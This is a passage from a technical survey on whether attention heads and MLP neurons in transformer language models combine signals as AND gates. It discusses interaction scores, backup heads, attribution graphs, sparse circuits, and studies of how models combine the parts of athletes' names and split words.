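A pair of heads can interact only when a third is present. Aghilar and colleagues prove that common pairwise scores handle this badly, using a three-way XOR as their example. Its output Y is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If any input is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is ½, whatever the other two are. The excess for inputs 1 and 2 therefore depends on input 3:

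- Input 3 unknown: ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0
- Input 3 known: Y − ½ − ½ + ½ = Y − ½, which is +½ or −½

Some standard scores count only the pair's own interaction and give zero, while others average over contexts and give +¼ or −¼. Neither kind shows that each input is useless alone but essential when the other two are known. Aghilar and colleagues' decomposition gives each input a synergy of ½, with no redundancy or unique contribution.

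The theorem is exact, but Aghilar and colleagues say it covers only this type of function. Their profile for a single input also does not show how many partners that input needs, since each input in a two-way XOR would again have a synergy of ½.

A three-way AND is a simpler case of the same problem. If the third head is present, the excess for the other two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the third head is ablated, all four responses are 0, and so is the excess. Testing pairs in an otherwise intact model will therefore detect the interaction, but restoring pairs in a fully ablated model will not.

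Taking the largest excess over all contexts solves this problem, because one of those contexts includes the third head. But the largest excess may come from a context in which most of the circuit is missing. A synergy of 0.383 means that two heads interact that strongly in some state of the circuit, and they could interact much more weakly in the intact model. A pair can also have both high synergy and high redundancy, if its excess is +0.3 in one context and −0.3 in another.

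Choosing the largest value can also turn noise into an apparent interaction. If a pair had no interaction, the largest of 256 independent noisy measurements would still average about 2.8 standard deviations above zero. Noise seems to have had little influence here, because several groups of pairs had a redundancy of 0.000, so none of their contexts produced a noticeable negative excess.

### Heads that matter only when others are missing

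Backup heads produce the opposite pattern from an AND. When Gong and colleagues ablated all eleven main and backup name movers in the IOI circuit together, the logit difference fell by 1.30, while the drops from ablating each head alone summed to only 0.67. Ablating only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, about as much as ablating only the three main heads (0.28).

Treating the main heads as one component and the backups as another gives the four responses. Relative to the model with neither group, the main heads alone add 1.00, the backups alone add 1.02, and both together add 1.30. Either group alone provides more than three quarters of the joint effect, so the two behave much like inputs to an OR gate.

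To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen set of heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. When they removed the three main name movers, this ranking scored 0.941 at separating the documented backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model scored 0.603. Even so, only four of the top eight heads in the ranking by growth were documented backups.

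Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring individual heads in the intact model may not distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one. Suppose the output depends on q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are missing, and b is the backup's signal. While q is 1, changing b has no effect, so the backup has the same gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head. When q is 0, the output depends entirely on b.

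When other heads are removed, the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with them, including interactions among three or more heads. One comparison therefore measures the total, though positive and negative interactions can cancel.

The same measurements could help find conjunctions. If A and B feed an AND gate, ablating A has a large effect while B is present and none once B is ablated. Because its effect shrinks, A would fall near the bottom of the ranking. Gong and colleagues searched only the top, where the backup heads are. Heads at the bottom would still need path patching to tell conjunctions from chains, because the effect of a head in a chain shrinks in the same way.

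The ranking was less reliable outside the documented IOI backups. Gong and colleagues compared it with a direct measure of how much each head compensated for the missing ones, in twelve tests covering four mechanisms. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.123.

### The cost of testing every pair

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Testing them all takes 10,441 runs over a set of prompts: one for each pair, one for each single head and one for the intact model. This is practical for a small model, but the number of runs grows quickly for larger combinations. There are 487,344 groups of three heads, and even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets.

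Including neurons gives about 142 million combinations of two heads and one neuron in GPT-2 small, because a neuron can receive signals from any head in its own layer or an earlier one. One run can record every neuron at once, so the number of runs grows more slowly than the number of results to check.

Fixing one side of the interaction reduces the number of runs, but it requires knowing which heads to remove. Gong and colleagues needed 283 runs, not counting the run of the intact model, to test 141 candidate heads against three heads removed together. Measuring each pair separately would have taken 567 runs and missed any interaction among three or more heads.

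Another option is to choose candidates from the weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores how closely the directions one component writes to match those another reads from. Scoring about 630 million connections in GPT-2 small, including those from heads to neurons, takes 15 seconds and doesn't require running the model on any text. A neuron with strong connections from two heads would be a natural candidate for a conjunction.

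But the score is only a first filter. It has no sign, so a head that blocks a neuron can score as highly as one that activates it. It shows only that a signal can reach the neuron, not that the neuron needs it. Scores well above or below chance are also common, occurring in 70–89% of the connections between heads.

### Chance results in a large search

Researchers who search many combinations and report the strongest result will find an apparent effect even if none exists. Suppose all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small were purely additive, and each measured excess had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 logits. The largest excess would still average about 0.19 logits, close to the average synergy that Aghilar and colleagues report for pairs of S-inhibition heads. With 142 million combinations of two heads and one neuron, a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand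 would flag about 142,000 by chance.

*The Communication Map* deals with this by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those it reports. In ablation studies, researchers can also choose candidate pairs on one set of prompts and measure them on another. If a pair stood out only because of random error, its measured effect should then fall towards zero.

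Gong and colleagues separated these steps when they tested their method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They used 32 sequences to identify the main induction heads, 16 to rank the remaining heads, and 64 to measure the damage from removing the ten top-ranked heads along with the main ones. Removing those ten did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but more than removing the ten next-strongest induction heads in only five. Random heads were the easier comparison because most of them have little to do with the task. Comparing against random pairs would make a search for conjunctions look more successful than it is for the same reason.

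## Tracing a neuron's activation back to attention heads

The simplest way to find which heads activate a particular neuron in an MLP layer is to compare how much each head contributes to the neuron's pre-activation. A head's contribution is the dot product of its output and the neuron's input weights. All of the contributions can be computed from a single run of the model.

These scores show how much each head contributed, but not whether the neuron needed it, which also depends on the neuron's threshold.

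### Heads that activate next-token neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, applied this method to next-token neurons. The output vector of such a neuron closely matches the embedding of one token, so the neuron makes the model more likely to predict that token. In GPT-2 Large, they chose the 40 best-matching neurons in each of the last five layers. They also studied two smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each neuron, the analysis had four steps:

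1. They ran 10,000 prompts through the model and kept the 20 on which the neuron's activation was highest. They then cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation.
2. On each prompt, they counted a head as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.
3. They selected heads that were active on 25–75% of the prompts and asked GPT-4 to explain what set those prompts apart.
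4. They gave GPT-4 this explanation and 10 new prompts, and asked it to predict when the head would be active.

The explanation score averages the accuracy of GPT-4's "active" predictions and the accuracy of its "inactive" predictions. Guessing would give about 0.5. The mean was 0.575 in GPT-2 Large and between 0.574 and 0.650 across the five models. Some heads scored much higher, but the typical explanation was only slightly better than a guess. For randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Large the mean was 0.558, so choosing next-token neurons made little difference. GPT-4 had particular trouble with heads that were active when a prompt repeated an earlier phrase, which is the kind of text induction heads work on.

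As a check, Neo and colleagues set the outputs of individual heads to zero. In all three GPT-2 models, this lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than where it was inactive. The difference was statistically significant, but the changes were small, perhaps because similar heads were also active or backup heads took over. The result links the head to the token but doesn't show that the effect went through the neuron, since a head can also promote a token directly or through other neurons.

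### Why these examples are not ANDs

One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "number". Head 519 (numbered across all layers) activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and head 548 activates it in phrases about identification, such as "mobile number". In GPT-2 Medium, two heads also activate a neuron that promotes "day", one in "one day" and the other in "present-day". If each head is inactive in the other's contexts, as the explanations suggest, the neuron doesn't need either head in particular.

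This is closer to an OR gate than to an AND gate. But a single neuron is poorly suited to computing an OR, so the two heads' contributions more likely add, with either one enough to cross the neuron's threshold. An example with both signals would settle the question, but the examples don't include one.

The "go" and "as" examples each describe a single head. One head activates the "as" neuron in "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as" or "so long as". All four phrases come from the prompts that activate the neuron most, so the neuron can respond strongly without that head. The "go" neuron also responds whether its head is active, as in "come and go", or inactive, as in "give it a go".

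Neo and colleagues' method for selecting heads makes this outcome almost inevitable. If a neuron needed two heads, both would probably be active on nearly all of its top prompts, so the 25–75% rule would exclude them.

A researcher could still use the same 10,000 prompts to find an AND, starting with the heads that are active on nearly all of a neuron's top prompts. Some of these heads will add the same amount on every prompt, so the researcher would look for two whose contributions vary across the full set. The researcher would then sort the prompts into four groups, according to whether both heads, only the first, only the second, or neither contributes strongly, and check whether the neuron is active only in the group with both.

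The top 20 prompts alone are not enough for this, because for an AND they would all fall into the same group. The cut-off for a strong contribution should also be fixed for each head. Neo and colleagues' cut-off depends on the other heads' activity, so a head that counts as inactive may still be contributing. The rest of the stream should make a similar contribution across prompts in the four groups. Path patching could then test the most promising pairs.

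### Six heads that add up

Some neurons respond to a general property of the text, and many heads contribute to them. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. The attention a token receives from these heads depends mainly on its position and only weakly on which token it is. The softmax denominator is therefore a sum over many tokens, none of which contributes much, so it stays fairly stable. Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant.

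With the denominators fixed, each token has a fixed effect on a neuron, apart from a weight that depends on its position. The six heads cover similar stretches of text, so Gibson could add their effects together:

contribution of the six heads ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ·c(tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, pᵢ is the weight that the heads give to that position, and c(t) is the total effect of token t on the neuron through all six heads. Computing c requires only the model's weights and the calibration text, so a researcher can list the words that most raise or lower a neuron's pre-activation without searching a large collection of text for examples that activate it.

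For neuron 704, the words with the strongest positive effects include "UK", "favour" and "Labour", and those with the strongest negative effects include "favor", "color" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it from its activations there. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or program code.

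On 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the estimated and actual contributions was 0.95. The estimates were less accurate for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of common words like "the". These results apply to first-layer neurons with the current token fixed as "the". Gibson considers the method harder to apply to the position encoding used in Pythia and many newer models.

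These neurons add evidence from many heads and then apply a threshold. Whether they need a particular head depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose that each of the six heads contributes 0.2 and that a ReLU neuron has a threshold of 1.0. Removing any one head lowers the total from 1.2 to 1.0 and silences the neuron, so ablation makes the heads look like a six-way AND gate. In a text with more British spellings, each head might contribute 0.3. The total would then be 1.8, and removing any one head would not silence the neuron.

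The heads' effects on the neuron are hard to separate using natural text, because the heads all process the same words and their signals rise and fall together. A researcher would have to use path patching to find out whether the neuron needs two particular heads.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for following a model's computation on one prompt back through many layers. Instead of neurons, the method uses features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

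They also hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. A feature's pre-activation is then the sum of its incoming edges, each an earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight fixed for that prompt. The full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the parts that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, while the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by only 20%.

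Two positive edges into a feature look the same whether the feature computes an AND or a sum. The transcoder's activation function, JumpReLU, outputs zero below a threshold and the unchanged pre-activation above it. The table shows two features that each receive 0.7 from A and 0.7 from B but have different thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges from A and B | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
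| Response to both | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Response with one input set to zero | 0.7 | 0 |
| Response with both inputs set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | +1.4 |
| Response with one input reversed in sign | 0 | 0 |

On the original prompt, the two features have the same edges and activation. Setting one input to zero shows that the first feature adds its inputs and the second is an AND gate. Reversing the sign of an input doesn't show this difference, because the reversed signal cancels the other one and turns off both features.

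This matters for interpreting Ameisen and colleagues' tests, in which they usually reversed features instead of setting them to zero. In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital" and "Analytics" to "say DA_" features. Reversing either the "Digital" or "Analytics" features lowered the activation of the "say DA_" features. Both an AND and a sum would give that result.

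A researcher who knows a feature's threshold can predict whether removing an input will silence the feature. It will if the input's edge is larger than the margin by which the pre-activation exceeds the threshold. In the table, the margin is 0.9 for the first feature and 0.4 for the second, so removing an input with an edge of 0.7 silences only the second.

Path patching can confirm the prediction. If the feature needs both signals, removing either one lowers its response as much as removing both. The test has to use the original model, because the transcoder may reproduce the MLPs' outputs by a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the original model and the transcoder-based one, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over later layers.

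Attribution graphs also don't identify individual heads. An edge between features at different positions adds up all the routes through attention, so the "Digital" and "Analytics" signals could arrive through one head, two, or many. A researcher would have to split each edge by head before testing a pair of heads. The graphs also miss conjunctions inside attention scores, because the method holds attention weights fixed. Later work by Kamath and colleagues on query and key features addressed part of that problem.

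### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that the model's own neurons can take the place of learned features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". When they left about 200 neurons intact and set all the others to their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it.

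Using neurons avoids the transcoder's errors, but the attribution still doesn't distinguish AND from addition. The attribution method, RelP, replaces each non-linear step with a linear approximation that holds for one prompt. Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies two readings of its input, and RelP gives each reading half the credit.

For example, the earlier SwiGLU neuron with one head per reading outputs 0.33 when both signals are present and 0 when only one is. RelP would give each head a score of about 0.16, as if the two heads had made separate contributions of that size. The scores add up to the full response, but neither matches the neuron's response to one signal alone, which is 0.

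*ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically describes graphs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, builds on the same method. Its edges connect token embeddings, neurons and output logits, so attention heads are again part of the edges, not separate nodes.

A score for each edge can't represent an interaction between two edges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore measures these interactions separately, by subtracting the sum of the two edges' individual effects from their joint effect, as ablation studies do for heads. It notes that parallel edges can interact through later non-linear steps even if patching one doesn't change what the other carries. Two heads that feed the same neuron can interact in this way.

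### Circuits small enough to read by hand

If a transformer has few enough connections, a researcher could read a gate directly from its weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron reads only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, called channels. To look for an AND, a researcher could list the channels that a neuron reads, find the heads that write to them, and compare the heads' contributions with the neuron's bias.

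The weights alone would not fully determine which heads activate a neuron, because at several points these models typically keep only the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero. A head's signal can therefore disappear when other values grow, even if the head's own output is unchanged.

Gao and colleagues reduced the models to the smallest circuits that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. They worked out three circuits by hand, and none contains a neuron that combines signals from two heads:

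- To close a string with the right quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP read the embedding of the opening mark. One detects that there is a mark and the other identifies its type. A later head uses the first signal to decide where to attend and copies the second. The neurons come before the head, so they receive nothing from it.
- To close a nested list, one head averages a signal for open brackets over the text, which gives a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head uses this measure in its query and responds only if the score is well above that of an attention sink. The two heads form a chain, and softmax supplies the threshold.
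- To remember whether a variable is a set or a string, one head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head matches it with the copy and retrieves the type. As in a minimal induction head, the score depends on one earlier head and an embedding.

The nearest case is in the nested-list circuit, where attention heads in two layers make highly correlated contributions to the channel that measures depth. Setting the second layer's contribution to zero raised the model's loss by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a linear function of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues concluded that the second layer mostly amplifies the first, and left it out of their description of the circuit. The two layers therefore add much the same signal, and another head, rather than a neuron, reads the result.

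Three circuits are too few to show that two-head neurons are rare, especially since Gao and colleagues chose these circuits for their apparent simplicity. They published the weights and reduced circuits for all the sparse models in their experiments, so other researchers could search the remaining circuits. But any result would apply to small models, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

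*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses less compute by starting from a model that is already trained. The method approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, creating intermediate units that each have only a few inputs and outputs. The researchers replaced single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The intermediate units are linear, so any AND still has to happen in the neuron's own non-linear step. The method could make it easier to see which heads can send signals to a neuron, but testing whether the neuron needs those signals would still require an intervention.

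A small transformer trained on logic problems comes closer to a conjunction. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, which it did with 99.76% accuracy. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. The first layer's single head brings together the two parts of each clause. The second layer's four heads then carry information about the clauses to the last position, where 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. A strong response from any one of these neurons is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable", so the output layer acts like an OR. Each neuron has to take account of all ten clauses, because one false clause rules out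 an assignment, so it computes a form of AND over clauses rather than heads. On average, each second-layer head attends to clauses throughout the formula, so one head can deliver several of the signals a neuron needs, and information about one clause can arrive through several heads.

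## Combining a first name and a surname

Google DeepMind's 2023 study of athletes' names comes closest to testing whether individual neurons in an ordinary language model compute ANDs. Each prompt began with a sentence about the golfer Tiger Woods, followed by a similar but unfinished one, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Google DeepMind used Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model that could name the right sport for many athletes, and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

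### How the two names meet

The researchers worked backwards from the model's answer. Head 20 in layer 16 (layer numbers start at zero) attends from the end of the prompt to the surname and copies the sport from there. They used the weights of this head and the model's output layer to build a linear classifier that reads the sport from the residual stream at the surname. The classifier was right for 98% of the athletes at layer 16 and about 90% at layer 6, so most of the lookup takes place in the first seven layers.

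Ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely disrupted the lookup, but replacing the outputs of all later attention layers with their averages did little damage. The first name therefore reaches the surname's position in the first two layers, and the MLPs perform the rest of the lookup.

For two-token names, the researchers simplified the model further by holding the attention patterns in the first two layers fixed and replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average. The first name then arrives through a fixed linear map. The surname comes from its own embedding and from MLP 0, which in Pythia takes only the current token's embedding as input because attention and MLP run in parallel. This leaves MLP layers 2 to 6, whose input is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. This reduced model identified the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

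Only one of the two signals therefore comes from attention heads. The study also treats the heads in the first two layers as a group, so it doesn't show which of them a particular neuron would need. But in the reduced model, nothing before layer 2 combines the names except by addition, so any conjunction has to arise in the five MLPs or in the normalisation before them.

### Why a sum of names is not enough

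Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but the model shouldn't conclude that someone called Michael Duncan does too. A linear classifier that reads the sum of the names can't make this distinction reliably. Suppose that each name contributes a fixed amount to a "basketball" score, and that the classifier answers "basketball" when the total is above 5:

| | Jordan (5) | Duncan (2) |
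|---|---|---|
| **Michael (1)** | 6 | 3 |
| **Tim (4)** | 9 | 6 |

The classifier accepts both real players and rejects Michael Duncan, but it gives Tim Jordan the highest score. Choosing different numbers would not fix this, because the two real players' scores always add up to the same total as the two swapped names' scores. If both real players are above the threshold, at least one swapped name must be too.

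A single ReLU neuron can be a strict AND gate for Michael Jordan, but it has the same limitation because it also starts from a sum. If it responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Two neurons, one for each player, would solve the problem by writing to the same "basketball" direction. But a separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so Google DeepMind expected the model to share neurons between athletes and tested two hypotheses about how it might do so.

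Detokenization means combining several tokens into a representation of the thing they name. Under the single-step detokenization hypothesis, each neuron responds to several athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. One neuron might compute "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)", which wrongly includes Michael Duncan. Other neurons would group Michael Jordan with different players, so only his name would activate all of his neurons. Each neuron would read the raw names and directly write every fact the model has stored about the athletes it responds to.

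Under the **hash and lookup** hypothesis, the first few MLPs hash the sum, scrambling it into a new vector for each full name. This vector is nearly at right angles to those for all other names, even ones that share a first name or surname. Later neurons match the hashed names to facts. A "plays basketball" neuron could respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the hashed vectors are no longer sums of a first-name vector and a surname vector.

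The researchers stated both hypotheses in a deliberately strong form so that experiments could prove them wrong.

### Testing the one-step AND

If every neuron reads the raw names and writes the finished facts, none of the five MLP layers needs another's output. To test this, the researchers took each pair of layers and replaced what one MLP sends to the other with its average, leaving the direct routes to later attention heads intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut paths from MLP 2. As they point out, this is fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis. MLP 2 might apply the same change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might depend on that change. Cutting the path would then reduce performance even if MLP 2 had not combined the names.

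In the second test, the researchers checked whether the same neurons supply different facts. They found nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan, and ablated every neuron in the five layers, one at a time, at the "Jordan" position. For each pair of facts, they compared the neurons' effects on the two answers. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and an Olympic year (1992), possibly because both answers are years.

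That result is evidence against the idea that a single neuron writes everything the model knows about an athlete. However, it covers only one athlete, and other neurons may have compensated for the ablations. It is also weak evidence about whether a neuron needs both names, since a strict AND gate for "Michael Jordan" could write just one fact.

The third test measured the conjunction. The researchers took about 100 first names and 100 surnames from their athletes and ran every combination through the model. For Michael Jordan, one combination contains both names, about 200 contain only one, and about 10,000 contain neither. They used the average responses to calculate each neuron's non-linear excess before and after its GELU, and counted only the increase as the neuron's own contribution.

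They multiplied each neuron's increase by its direct effect on head 20 in layer 16 and added up the results. The median total was only about 23% of the excess that reached the sport classifier through this head, so most of the conjunction came from neurons that passed on or built upon ANDs from earlier layers. But in the reduced model the input to layer 2 is a sum, so those earlier ANDs must have come from a neuron's activation function or from normalisation. The lookup therefore takes more than one step, but it may still use AND neurons.

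The 23% figure depends on several choices. In many neurons, the excess was negative before the GELU, which then reduced every response to nearly zero. An excess that rises from −2 to 0 looks like a contribution of +2, although the neuron outputs almost nothing in all four conditions. The researchers therefore counted negative pre-GELU excesses as zero. They acknowledge that this clamping may be unprincipled, since a model could use the dip in GELU below zero to compute an AND, but their attempts to allow for this still gave ratios far below 1. The result also seemed robust to several ways of filtering and combining the neurons, but they advise against relying too heavily on such a complicated measurement.

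### Testing hash and lookup

The results contradicted pure hashing, which would scramble known and unknown names alike and hide the sport until the lookup began. The researchers trained a separate linear classifier to predict the sport from the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the names and testing on the rest. Even on the sum of the raw names, a classifier was right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, probably because some names are distinctive. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1.

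A weaker version of the hypothesis did better. If an MLP layer were linear in the two names, its output f would satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan).

The researchers measured the distance between the two sides and divided it by the distance after replacing the swapped names with unrelated unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer is perfectly linear, and a ratio of 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than arbitrary names are. Most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. When the researchers shuffled the layers' weights and biases, the ratio fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, so training made these layers less linear than shuffled ones. In the residual stream, which also retains the original sum, the ratio rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

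Moving every term in the equation to one side gives the non-linear excess of the whole layer, with Tim Duncan as the "neither" case. The researchers' measure uses only the size of this excess, so a layer full of OR or XOR neurons could score as highly as one full of ANDs. The ratio therefore shows that the MLPs combine the two names non-linearly, but not which function they compute.

### The baseball neuron

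Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was easier to interpret than the rest. It responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and its activation separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 89.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It promoted "baseball" and suppressed "football" through head 20 in layer 16. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559.

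This neuron partly amplifies signals from earlier layers. Its input weights point in a similar direction to its output weights (cosine similarity 0.456), so it responds to the same kind of signal that it writes. When the researchers removed the output direction and two other directions associated with baseball from its input weights, the separation score still reached 83%. The neuron therefore also responds to other information about baseball players, perhaps including hashed names.

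To check for information specific to each athlete, the researchers removed everything in each athlete's vector that a combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce. The neuron still separated baseball players from the others with a score of about 60%. The researchers later realised that this result was ambiguous, because if every baseball player's vector contains the same "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the procedure may not remove that direction completely.

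The neuron isn't dedicated to baseball either. In news articles it responded to baseball and sometimes to cricket, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links". None of these tests shows that it needs both a first name and a surname. It responds to many players, so it can't be a strict AND gate for any one of them. Given the argument about swapped names, it more likely reads combinations that earlier neurons have formed.

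Google DeepMind thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, but they did reject the simplest account, in which individual neurons combine the raw names and write all the facts in one step. Their results fit better with a conjunction that builds up over several layers, where later neurons amplify partial results and match them to particular facts. They also rejected an account in which strict hashing is followed by a separate lookup, although the layers do break up the sum of the names.

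### Heads that match names

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives more detail on the heads that bring in the first name. It used the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer to calculate which earlier tokens each head favours for a given current token. For "Obama", "Barack" was among the top five tokens in three heads. In another head, "Michael" ranked first for "Jackson" and "Albert" ranked first for "Einstein".

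A head with these preferences compares the two names in its attention score, before any neuron receives them. If the model relied mainly on this comparison to combine the names, attention would compute the conjunction rather than the MLPs. In Pythia-2.8B the comparison seems to matter little, because the reduced model lost hardly any accuracy when Google DeepMind fixed the attention patterns. The GPT-2 weights also suggest that several heads can supply the same first name, so a neuron might depend on the name without depending on any one head.

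### Putting split words back together

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied a similar process in Llama2-7B with pieces of words in place of names. They split words that the model normally receives as one token into two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". Near the end of the model, they compared the residual stream at the second piece with the one for the intact word. The results varied widely between words, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", which was split into "err" and "or".

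These two words have the same second piece, so any difference between them must come from the first. When Busigin and Pinter copied the layer 1 attention output from the successful word into the failed one in pairs like this, the result moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, but copying the layer 1 MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. This matches the division of labour in the athletes study, but Busigin and Pinter tested the MLP as a whole and didn't identify the neurons involved.

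Three heads supplied most of the attention signal. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, which is 15 points more than the sum of the separate effects. The extra 15 points could come from an AND between heads. They could also come from a stronger version of one signal if a later component has a threshold, since all three heads carry information about the same piece of the word. The measurement also comes 29 layers later and uses cosine similarity, which isn't linear.

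Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. The similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, and then declined. They conclude that the MLP works as a continuous transformation, not a discrete gate. But scaling the output doesn't test for thresholds inside the layer. If every neuron were a strict AND gate, halving the layer's output would halve each active gate's contribution, and the final similarity could still change smoothly. Looking for a threshold would require scaling the signal that the attention heads send to the MLP.

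The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which Pythia also uses, and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Google DeepMind's five MLPs fall within the one-to-five range.

Words and names longer than two tokens could provide a real two-head case, because the last position needs information about at least two earlier tokens. Google DeepMind's neuron experiments focused on two-token names. Busigin and Pinter found that in words of up to six tokens, the middle positions act as relays. A single head may therefore bring the last position information about several earlier tokens. Any test on these longer words would have to distinguish two separate signals from one signal relayed through the middle positions.

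### Single neurons for famous names

Some newer evidence suggests that one neuron can matter for many facts about a person after all. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and chose the neuron with the strongest and most consistent activation at the last token of the name. For 99% of the entities, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5.

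The neuron for Barack Obama is in layer 2. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons had a similarly specific effect. This intervention can exaggerate how much the model depends on a neuron, because it makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual output instead of only removing its contribution.

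Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating the neuron was enough. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity's activations, and then set the neuron to a value based on the real name. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, a correct first token was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which makes the result look better than a fixed strength would.

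These neurons resemble the reusable units in single-step detokenization more closely than anything Google DeepMind found in Pythia. The difference may depend on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and 5 of those 40 also passed the activation test. The entities were also famous, which makes a dedicated neuron more useful to a model than it would be for obscure entities.

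Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that familiarity matters in other models too. They trained a prompt vector that makes a model write out a full name given only the residual stream from the name's last token. The best models, including Pythia-6.9B, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Phi-2, also among the best, reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length in tokens. This fits the evidence against pure hashing, which would treat frequent and rare names alike.

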